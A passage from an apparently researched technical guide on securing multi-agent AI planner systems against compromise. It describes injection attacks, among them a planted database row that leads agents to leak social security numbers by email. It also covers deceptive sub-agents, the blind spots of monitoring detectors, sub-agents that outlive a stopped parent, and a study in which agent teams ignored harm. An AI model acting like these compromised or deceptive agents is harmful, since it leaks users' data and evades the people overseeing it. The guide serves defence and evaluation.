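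The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, is stricter about tokens. Its *Authorization* (version of 28 July 2026) limits each token to one server. A server must reject tokens meant for others and must not pass them on, so a token for the staff database would be useless at the mail server. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connections over the web. Tools that run on the same machine normally take their credentials from the environment they start in.

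MCP also allows an agent's authority to grow during a session. When a token does not cover a request, the server returns an error listing the missing permissions. Software acting for a user should then normally request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new ones. This is convenient for legitimate work but conflicts with attenuation. If a planted row makes the database agent query the private table, the server's genuine error message could lead the software to request access to that table. If the service that issues tokens grants the request automatically, the attack succeeds despite the narrow starting scope. A planner system should send such requests back to the user, or refuse them when the original task did not need the extra access.

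Older web standards fill part of the gap. Muruaga notes that OAuth, the family of standards on which MCP's rules build, has an extension that can record a chain of parties acting for one another. The extension does not work out a smaller scope at each step, so a team that adopts it still has to do that itself.

### Official guidance is still at an early stage

NIST has started work on agent identity but has not yet produced a reference design. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Comments closed on 2 April, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and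 Authorization*, offers a summary of those comments and lists a draft project description among the remaining steps.

NIST's post recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one recipient, using standards that companies can already adopt. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for tokens that would carry details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help reduce authority at each step. That is close to what a planner needs, but a team building a planner today has to supply the equivalent itself.

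### Harm that the rules allow

Permission checks cannot stop an agent from doing harm with an action it is allowed to take. In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, 60.4 per cent of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm still got through, because each needed only one permitted action with harmful details. Likewise, in the company assistant, a compromised notification agent can send Sam a false figure if the manager's request allows an email to Sam.

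In the AgentDojo test, 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as adding a calendar event when the task also involved writing something. Dividing "write" into narrower types would stop some of these attacks. Stopping others would require checking the contents of the call, which Muruaga leaves to other software.

The remaining four attacks succeeded because the policy did not forbid reading and then deleting. A single omission can do much more damage. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent policy, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9 per cent. On another benchmark, two kinds of data-export tool were labelled "write" instead of "send", and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded. Neither mistake would produce an error message or interfere with ordinary work.

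Muruaga suggests listing the outcomes that must never happen, then working out which combinations of actions would cause each one. The policies in these tests needed only three to nine forbidden pairs, plus a few longer sequences, so a person could review them. A team should also try to cause each forbidden outcome to check that the gateway blocks it, though this will not reveal outcomes missing from the list.

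An attacker can also spread the actions over two sessions. Muruaga's gateway starts each session with an empty history, so it allows an agent to read private data in one session and send email in the next. That is harmless if the agents keep no data between sessions, as in the redesigned company assistant. If they keep a conversation history or shared memory, they can still have the private data after the gateway's record of who read it is gone. The gateway therefore has to keep that record for at least as long as the agents keep the data.

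## Merging results when one of them may be false

Suppose every permission check in the company assistant works, but the database agent reports that legal has the fewest staff when finance actually does. The planner repeats the error in its reply and the manager acts on it, although no agent has broken a rule. Preventing this kind of harm depends on how the planner merges results.

A designer has five main options. The table lists them in a sensible order to try, starting with the cheapest.

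| Method | In the company assistant | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only structured fields | The report contains a department from the official list and a whole number | A false number in the right format |
| Keep the source attached to each claim | The figure arrives with the query and the rows behind it | A false row in the table |
| Check against something outside the agents | Ordinary code counts the staff in each department | An error in the records that the code counts |
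| Ask several agents and compare | Three database agents each work out the answer | Anything that misleads most of them at once |
| Pass disagreement to the user | The manager sees both figures and where each came from | Errors on which the agents agree |

An outside check, where one exists, is the strongest of these methods. A fixed query can count staff without any language model, a test suite can show whether a program works, and a script can check the mail server's log to confirm that an email went out. If ordinary code can settle a question, polling more agents adds little.

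### Warnings that summaries drop

A source or a warning stays attached to a claim only if software keeps it there. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, coding agents wrote warnings that never reached the planner. In Naik and colleagues' tests, a paraphrase removed the signs of an attack.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect of losing one such warning. Eleven models had to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Each request came with a note claiming that the action was authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5 per cent of the risky actions when the note marked this claim as unverified, and 60 per cent when it did not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's approval rate rose from 6 to 98.5 per cent without the mark.

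The mark can disappear even without an attacker. Models that shortened notes for storage lost its meaning in 36 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and summarisers lost it in 10 to 13 per cent. When a summariser and then a memory model handled the notes, three models responsible for approving actions accepted 57 to 81 per cent of risky ones, up from 5 per cent or less. These were small models. A better summariser preserved the wording 98 per cent of the time, but the approval rate was still 43 to 48 per cent.

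Telling the approving models to reject unverified claims helped some of them, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. Ordinary code should probably also act on that status, because some models ignore it. Mistral-7B approved every risky action even when the status was attached.

A summary can also invent a rule. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), an agent's handover note to its successor turned an earlier rejection into an approval requirement that was not in the record. The successor asked for confirmation in all four runs with this note, and in none after the researchers changed the note to say that publishing needed no approval. It followed the note either way, so it could just as readily follow a summary that wrongly waived a real requirement.

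### How many agents can outvote a false answer

If the planner puts the same question to several agents and takes the majority answer, it needs 2f+1 agents to outvote f false ones, because the f+1 honest answers then outnumber the f false answers. With one liar it needs three agents in total, and with three liars it needs seven. This assumes that the planner counts honestly and that all the honest agents give the same correct answer.

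Agents that must agree without a trusted coordinator need a larger group, because a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents. Suppose one agent in a group of three tells the second "yes" and the third "no". When the second and third compare the messages they received, each finds a contradiction and cannot tell which of the other two agents is faulty. Engineers call an agent that can misbehave in any way *Byzantine*. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts the classical 1982 result that a group needs 3f+1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

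Without a trusted planner, seven agents can tolerate only two malicious ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of three malicious agents among seven, for which the classical guarantee no longer holds. If a trusted planner counted the votes, the four honest agents could still outvote the other three, but a compromised planner could announce any result.

Language models also fit the classical assumptions poorly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's answers vary from run to run and that the number of compromised agents can grow during a task.

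Experiments have given conflicting results on whether agents can reach agreement when some are unreliable. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents built on Qwen3 models had to agree on a number and had no reason to prefer one over another. A single Byzantine agent made the group's success rate collapse. But *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven could still reach consensus on school mathematics problems with six malicious members.

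The type of task may explain the difference. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem has a reason to reject six wrong answers, but it has no way to check an arbitrary number. A planner that cannot read the staff table is closer to the second situation.

### Why agents fail together

Adding voters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each err 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another:

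```
Exactly two wrong:  3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
All three wrong:        0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
Wrong majority:                           0.028
```

If three checkers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they share a model and make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single checker. If they all rely on the same poisoned document, they may all be wrong whenever a question depends on it.

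Most real systems fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two checkers both accept a false claim:

```
p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent of false claims get past both when their errors are independent. The rate rises to 5 per cent if the weaker checker makes every error that the stronger one makes.

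Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven developers. They judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of votes:

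```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)
```

The panel of nine judges had an average correlation φ of 0.391, which gave it the weight of only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was 72.0 per cent accurate, against 71.8 per cent for its best member and about 94 per cent expected from independent judges. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

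Unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so agreement was still useful evidence, though far from proof. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because people disagree about many of these sentence pairs.

Better models still make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A vote can only select an answer that at least one model gave, so no voting rule could have produced a correct answer to those problems.

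Voting can also discard a correct answer that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Using models from different developers is a common remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models by reading truth judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the judgements, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

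Deliberately choosing models that fail differently worked somewhat better in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It reduced wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, by 4.3 per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but by less than 1.5 on three others.

For security, varying the evidence probably matters more than varying the models. Three different models that read the same planted row are all relying on one source. Checking the staff table against payroll records would give the company assistant a second source, provided neither was copied from the other.

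A team can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask each checker separately whether two statements are true: that legal has fewer staff than finance, and that legal has at least as many. Exactly one is true, so a checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers do this, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of text answers, this method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors. It misses checkers that accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

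### One faulty member in a group

The structure of a multi-agent system affects how much damage a faulty agent does. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

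| Structure | How the agents work | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent draws on several others | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The drop in performance also depended on the task. It was 22.6 per cent for writing code, 9.9 per cent for mathematics, and about 5 per cent for translation and for judging texts.

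Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. The company assistant's planner sees only one version of each result, so it may be no safer than a linear system. The study also had only two systems of each type, and they differed in more than structure.

In tests, two remedies together recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance that the more vulnerable systems had lost. One was to tell every agent to challenge what it received, and the other was to add an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. This result applies only while the inspector is honest.

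In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a merging agent that answered multiple-choice questions about a story it could not see. Six other agents, in two layers, each received part of the story, and the second layer also read the first layer's notes. The merging agent used the second layer's notes to answer. It was right 92.8 per cent of the time when all six agents were honest. When one deceptive agent in the second layer argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent. Without any notes, the same model scored 37.9 per cent.

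This was the most severe case reported, and the models tested are now old. Larger merging models were less affected, but their accuracy also fell. The group was especially vulnerable because each agent held different information, so the honest agents could not always contradict the false one's claims. Planner systems often divide work in the same way.

### Confident agents and debate

Letting the agents discuss their answers might also help, but discussion can destroy the independence that makes voting useful. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with separate reflection on 2,400 questions. In each test, three copies of a small open model answered and then revised their answers for three rounds. They could read one another's responses only in the debates.

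Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when agents reflected separately. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected separately.

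The study also found that in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the argument accounted for 69 per cent of a message's influence and the answer itself for the rest. In all three models, saying an agent had a good track record had more effect than calling it a professor. An attacker-controlled sub-agent can easily supply both a fluent argument and a false track record.

Stronger models can also persuade each other deliberately. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that agents with instructions to persuade redirected another agent's research 21 percentage points more often than agents without them.

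Weighting votes by each agent's stated confidence would reward a faulty agent for overstating its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method for assuming that faulty agents report their confidence honestly, and instead has the receiving agent calculate the confidence.

A team that wants its agents to debate should first collect and store their separate answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate can erase the disagreement that a later check needs.

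### True statements that mislead

A sub-agent can also mislead a planner without lying. A database agent controlled by an attacker might truthfully report that the legal department has three staff in London and that the finance department has five in total. If the planner overlooks the words "in London", it will conclude that legal is smaller than finance.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this kind of deception with 1,090 rumours from six news events. A group of agents selected truthful material and arranged it into social media posts that suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. In one case, the posts placed a count of 13 people among reports about hostages in a Sydney café, and the model reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages.

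Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran each model five times on the same posts and combined the results. With majority voting, the models still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the original posts and all five reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. Voting helped little, which is unsurprising because five runs of one model on the same posts are far from independent. These figures count claims that the posts did not establish, some of which may have been true.

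Checking each statement separately cannot catch this deception, because every statement is true. The proposed remedy is to check whether any single post would establish the claim. A model labels each post according to whether it establishes the claim, only suggests it, undermines it or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts promote a claim that none of them establishes. It did so for 91.1 per cent of the misleading sets of posts and 4.4 per cent of ordinary sets about the same events. Giving models this assessment improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

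The monitor cannot recognise a sound conclusion that needs two sources. It found direct support in only 38.8 per cent of the sets that the researchers built the same way around non-rumour claims. An alarm is therefore a better reason to mark a claim as an inference, or to look for more evidence, than to reject it.

### Which answers can go to a vote

Voting works best when ordinary code can tell whether two answers match. The next table applies this to common kinds of result.

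| Kind of result | Can agents vote on it? | How to merge it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, a choice from a list, or an exact count | Yes | Compare the answers in code |
| An estimate | Partly | Take the median |
| A summary or report | Not as a whole | Split it into claims and keep each claim's source |
| A fact that only one agent can look up | No | Open the source or find another one |
| A program | Rarely | Run tests that the agents did not write |
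| A plan | Not step by step | Choose one complete plan and check it |
| Permission to act | No | Use the policy check and the user's approval |

The median is a good way to merge estimates because honest agents may give slightly different numbers. If at most f of 2f+1 estimates are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest ones. A plan needs a different method because steps that each win a majority vote may not work together.

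Free text is harder to merge because someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. If a language model does this, it is another component that an attacker can deceive. Splitting a summary into claims helps, but a vote on those claims cannot reveal a fact that every agent left out. Multiple-choice tests can also make groups look more reliable than they are. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

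When answers conflict, the planner should not be free to choose which to believe. In one case described by Mao and colleagues, a planner had to consult two of its four sub-agents and kept consulting the same two. One of them sent a warning but later also reported success, and the planner went ahead with the harmful action without hearing from the other two.

Ordinary code can instead choose which agents to ask, store their separate answers and hold any action that depends on a disputed result. In the company assistant, the manager would see "legal, three" and "finance, two" with the source of each, instead of one polished sentence. The system should first try to settle the conflict with an outside check, so that people are asked about few enough disputes to read each one carefully.

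## Detecting, containing and undoing a compromise

A planner that merges results carefully will still accept a false report if nothing contradicts it. The operator then has to notice the problem, contain it and repair what it changed, which all depends on what the system was already recording when the attack began.

### What to record

An ordinary log lists events by time. It might show that the database agent read a public row at 10:02 and queried the private table at 10:03, but not whether the row led to the query. For tests of how attacks spread, Yang and colleagues recommend a graph instead. Its points are events such as messages, memory operations, tool results and delegations. Its links show which earlier events supplied the data, triggered the step or passed on the authority. An operator investigating a real incident needs the same information. For the company assistant's email leak,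 the record might look like this:

| Event | What happened | Earlier events it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asks for the smallest department | – |
| 2 | The planner instructs the database agent and delegates read access | 1 |
| 3 | A query returns public rows, including the planted one | 2 |
| 4 | A query returns the private table | 2, 3 |
| 5 | The database agent reports to the planner | 2, 3, 4 |
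| 6 | The planner instructs the notification agent | 1, 5 |
| 7 | The email tool sends the numbers to an outside address | 6 |
| 8 | The planner saves a note about the "required" address, if it has a memory | 5 |

An investigator can follow the links back from event 7 to the planted row, then forward from event 3 to everything the row may have affected, including a memory entry that a search for the row's exact words could miss. The record should also keep the value that each memory write replaced, or nobody will be able to restore it.

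Software can record that the row was in the agent's context when the agent wrote the second query, but not whether the model acted on it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a suspected path by replaying the run with part of it removed. Here, the operator would repeat the manager's question several times on a copy of the system without the planted row.

Such records are rare even in research. Of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 recorded full traces, and only one of those included an explicit dependency graph. A central record also gathers private data in one place, so it needs its own access controls. The agents should not be able to edit it.

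### Detectors that look at the pattern of communication

Detectors that check each message by itself can miss the company assistant's leak, because the planted instruction may reach the planner as a reasonable-sounding sentence in an otherwise correct report. Other detectors compare messages across agents and take into account which agents communicate with each other.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for compromised agents by analysing the messages agents send each other. After each round, the software converts every agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages, then estimates how likely it is that the agent is compromised. The software cuts suspected agents' outgoing links before the next round. The network has to learn from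 conversations in which someone has labelled the attackers.

The table shows results for a star-shaped group, the pattern closest to a planner and its sub-agents. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or wrongly at the start, after three rounds without the defence, and after three rounds with it.

| Model (all from 2024) | Misinformation about common-sense questions | Attacks through tools |
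|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.1 → 48.8, or 29.1 with G-Safeguard | 2.7 → 40.2, or 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.6 → 41.0, or 29.1 | 0.8 → 6.7, or 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.9 → 55.6, or 34.0 | 49.1 → 70.7, or 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.0 → 56.9, or 30.3 | 6.7 → 16.7, or 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7 → 74.4, or 29.1 | 17.9 → 67.9, or 25.0 |

The measure also counts ordinary wrong answers, which is partly why the middle column starts so high. In most cases, G-Safeguard kept the rate close to where it began, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the defence than without it when the attack came through tools. *INFA-Guard* (2026), by another group, also found in its tests that G-Safeguard helped, reducing the success of tool attacks from 67.5 to 13.1 per cent with GPT-4o mini.

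*GroupGuard* (2026) also found that looking at the pattern was more accurate than reading single texts. On one attack by colluding agents, a text-only detector was 64.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.4 per cent for G-Safeguard and 83.2 per cent for the paper's own method.

A detector with accuracy figures like these can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, one of which is an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal requests. It would raise about 50 false alarms a day and at most one real one. Teams choosing a detector should therefore ask for its false-alarm rate on traffic like theirs, which G-Safeguard's main results do not give.

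Labelled attacks are also hard to obtain. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a detector on normal traffic alone. They create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' messages, and teach the network to separate these from the rest. In use, each agent's score depends on how little it resembles the others:

```
score(i) = −(average similarity between agent i and all agents)
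```

The software then cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores, but it needs some way to decide how many agents to cut off. In its tests, *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) gave BlindGuard the number of poisoned agents, which a real operator would not have.

This approach suits groups of agents that answer the same question better than it suits most planner systems. The company assistant's three agents have different jobs, so each is an outlier in some sense, and the planner has more links than the others. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reports replacing part of BlindGuard to handle a similar imbalance in a recommendation system.

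Both detectors act after messages have arrived, when private data may already have leaked. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before they are delivered. It uses a neural network to estimate how a message would change the state of each agent and of the whole group, and holds the message if either estimate is too far from normal. In a pilot with six agents, a tool attack changed no agent's state by more than 3 per cent but changed the combined state by 52 per cent, which suggests that checking agents one at a time could miss such an attack.

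SAIGuard blocks hostile messages from outside and asks the sender to rewrite any internal message that someone has altered. This avoids isolating an agent that the system needs, such as the planner. However, if an attacker has deceived the database agent by planting an instruction in a database row, the agent may repeat that instruction when it rewrites its report.

| Detector | What it must be able to see | What it learns from | When it acts |
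|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of single messages | One message at a time | Examples, or nothing | Before or after delivery |
| G-Safeguard | Every agent's messages and the links between agents | Labelled attacks | After each round |
| BlindGuard | The same | Normal traffic | After each round |
| SAIGuard | The same, plus each agent's role, memory and tools | Normal traffic | Before delivery |

A detector that monitors only messages between agents would also miss the copying attack, which needs no suspicious message. The query log is a better place to look for this attack.

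Detectors designed for attacks may not catch ordinary faults. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested graph-based detectors on malicious agents, not on problems such as out-of-date data. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) ran 25 detection methods on agents that made natural mistakes while solving simulated escape rooms. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rate a faulty action as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

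With fully labelled training data, G-Safeguard scored 0.83. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that does not use the communication graph, scored 0.88. Language models acting as judges without examples scored only 0.54 to 0.60, and cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. The hardest mistakes to detect were in choosing which puzzle to solve next, the part of the test closest to a planner's job, where the average score was 0.51. Detectors also tended to miss the first error in a chain more often than later ones, so an alarm may point to an agent that only passed the error on.

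### Agents that leave problems to each other

Agents could also report problems, but they may do this less in a team than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Neither setup included an attacker.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. The gap also depended on the task. When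 the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Several changes to the team might plausibly have helped:

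| Change to the sepsis team | Estimated gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and trying to fix harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (may be due to chance) | 74% |
| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Add both the lead and the document | 31.8 | 62% |

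Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Combining the lead and the document helped most reliably on both programming tasks. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the news task, where it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also used only Claude models.

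Srinivasan and colleagues gave the safety lead permission to change any file. In a system that has to resist attackers, this permission would make the lead a valuable target. A safer version would probably let the lead read everything and stop the task, but not rewrite other agents' work or approve actions that the policy check forbids. The study did not test this narrower role.

### Why people approve too readily

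A person can hold final responsibility by approving sensitive actions before they happen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene. Planner systems make this more likely because several sub-agents can ask for approval while handling a single request.

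People have good reasons to stop reading carefully. If a manager approves 40 emails a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the manager will see a malicious one about once every 250 working days. Almost every careful check finds nothing, and each refusal delays real work. The manager may also see only an agent's description of the action, which will sound reasonable if the agent is relying on a false report. A manager who assumes the planner or a reviewing agent has already checked the email has even less reason to read it carefully.

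These arguments suggest some practical rules:

- Ask for approval only where an action could do serious harm and ordinary code cannot decide.
- Have ordinary code show the exact recipient, text and data sources, without an agent's summary.
- Bind the approval to that exact action, as Muruaga's approval tokens do.
- Refuse the action if nobody answers.
- Occasionally include a harmless test request that the person should reject.

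The last rule gives the team an error rate for its human reviewers.

### Containing one branch with Agent-ZTA

Shutting down the whole assistant is the simplest response to an alarm, but it interrupts everyone's work. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting only the affected *branch*, meaning one chain of delegation within one piece of work. "ZTA" stands for zero-trust architecture, in which every request needs a fresh check, even if it comes from a familiar component.

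A sub-agent's credentials can remain valid after an attacker compromises the agent that delegated the task. Agent-ZTA therefore distinguishes the most an agent could ever do from what it may do now:

```
E = D ∩ C ∩ K
```

E, the set of actions the agent may take at this moment, is the overlap of three sets. D contains the actions that the agent's delegation allows, C contains those that the branch's current mode allows, and K contains those that the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. An alarm can shrink E, but nothing can make it larger than D.

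A branch can be in one of three modes. *Normal* mode adds no restrictions, *restricted* mode allows a shorter list of actions, and *jail* mode allows only a few safe ones, such as reading approved diagnostic material. Ordinary code makes every decision, and it refuses an action if the policy needs an agent's status and the record is missing or out of date.

An alarm about one agent can affect both the agents it directs and the agent directing it. If the planner is compromised, the database agent can lose access even though its own credentials are valid. If the database agent reads a hostile row, the policy can mark the planner's work on that request for reassessment without restricting its work for other users.

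In the email leak, the notification agent is neither above nor below the database agent, so the restriction has to pass up to the planner and then down again. The policy must therefore treat the planner's whole response to the manager's request as affected, because restricting only the path from the manager to the database agent would leave the email tool available.

Khan and Syed give a specification with worked examples but no experiments. Their model relies on another system to report a compromise. Its restrictions take effect only at the next checked request, and it cannot cancel an action in progress. Jail mode limits permissions, but a compromised program can still run unless a sandbox confines it. Refusing actions when a status record is missing also lets an attacker block work by delaying those records.

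### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it created. A child agent may run as a separate process, wait for a scheduled task or keep its own conversation open. The company assistant has only fixed sub-agents, but a later version might create a temporary agent to watch for replies to an email. If an operator then stopped the planner, the temporary agent could keep following planted instructions, using credentials that still work.

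The software that starts agents should keep a list of running agents for the operator, showing each one's parent, task, credentials and scheduled work. The operator should send the stop command to that software, because a compromised parent might not pass it on. Giving each agent credentials that expire when its parent's do provides a second limit.

Agent-ZTA could also help if the policy requires the parent's current status. Once the parent stops sending status updates, its record goes out of date and the child's next protected request fails. The child can still use any tool that bypasses the check, so the operator has to end the child's process as well.

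Researchers have rarely tested these situations. Of the 44 evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit, 42 kept the same agents throughout, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new ones.

### Responding to a poisoned row

Suppose the mail log shows that the company assistant has sent social security numbers to an outside address. The order of steps proposed below combines Yang and colleagues' requirements for recovery with branch containment. It has not been tested.

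1. **Stop actions.** Block the email tool and all database writes in ordinary code, not by instructing the planner. Save the logs and the agents' contexts before anything clears them.
2. **Suspend the affected branch.** Put every request that read the planted row into jail mode. If the records cannot show which requests those were, suspend them all.
3. **Revoke delegated rights.** Cancel the delegation records for those requests and make sure that the tools reject them. Replace any password or access key that an affected agent could have read.
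4. **Stop child agents.** End every agent that an affected agent created, along with its scheduled tasks, and check that none is still making calls.
5. **Trace copies.** Follow the causal record forward from the row through conversation histories, memory, ledgers, files and summaries. Search for the text as well, in case a link is missing from the record.
6. **Restore.** Remove the row and its copies, return altered data to a version from before the attack, and start the agents with empty contexts. Change the department-name field so that nobody can plant the same text again.
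7. **Verify.** On an isolated copy, repeat the manager's question with and without the planted text. Check that the private-table query and the outside email no longer occur, then reopen the tools one at a time.

If the operator revokes rights before looking for child agents, any agent they miss can do less. They have to trace copies of the planted instruction before restoring memory, because a surviving copy could put the instruction back into the clean memory. The company also has to deal with the people whose numbers leaked, since repairing the assistant won't retrieve the email.

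### Why stopping the spread does not repair the system

Cutting an agent's links stops new messages from spreading, but it does not change what other agents have already stored. If the planner saved the attacker's address as company policy, it can follow that policy next week without another message from the database agent. An attacker who has copied an access key can also keep using it until someone replaces it, even if every agent is offline.

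Deleting the original source of a false claim can leave the claim elsewhere in the system. A summary may repeat it in different words, and another agent may have used that summary to write a plan. Yang and colleagues say that recovery requires finding this derived material, withdrawing any authority it inherited, repairing the stored data and confirming that the protected property holds again.

*OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes INFA-Guard, which goes a little further than cutting links. It distinguishes agents that began an attack from those that others infected, then replaces the attackers and corrects the infected agents' outputs. This could preserve more useful work than isolating all of them, but correcting an output does not remove a false entry that has already reached another agent's memory.

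Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker, some agents have already been compromised. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. The usual measures contribute to this gap. A test that ends when the attack stops spreading would pass a defence even if the planner's memory still contained the attacker's address.

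## Testing the whole system and reading the numbers

A team testing whether a planner system is secure has to follow each attack from the text that starts it to the harm it could do and whatever it leaves behind. Testing each agent separately is not enough, because no single agent handles every step of the company assistant's email leak.

### A test procedure

These steps apply recommendations by Yang and colleagues to a system that its developers have already mapped:

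1. State the property to protect, what the attacker controls and which records would reveal a violation. For the company assistant, the property could be that no social security number leaves the private table except in a reply to a manager who asked for it. The mail log and the public table would show a breach.
2. Plant an attack at every entry on the map, and check that the agent concerned read it.
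3. Record how far each attack gets.
4. Repeat the attacks with each defence removed in turn.
5. Give a single agent the same task, tools, permissions and attacks.
6. Run ordinary requests with the defences on and off.

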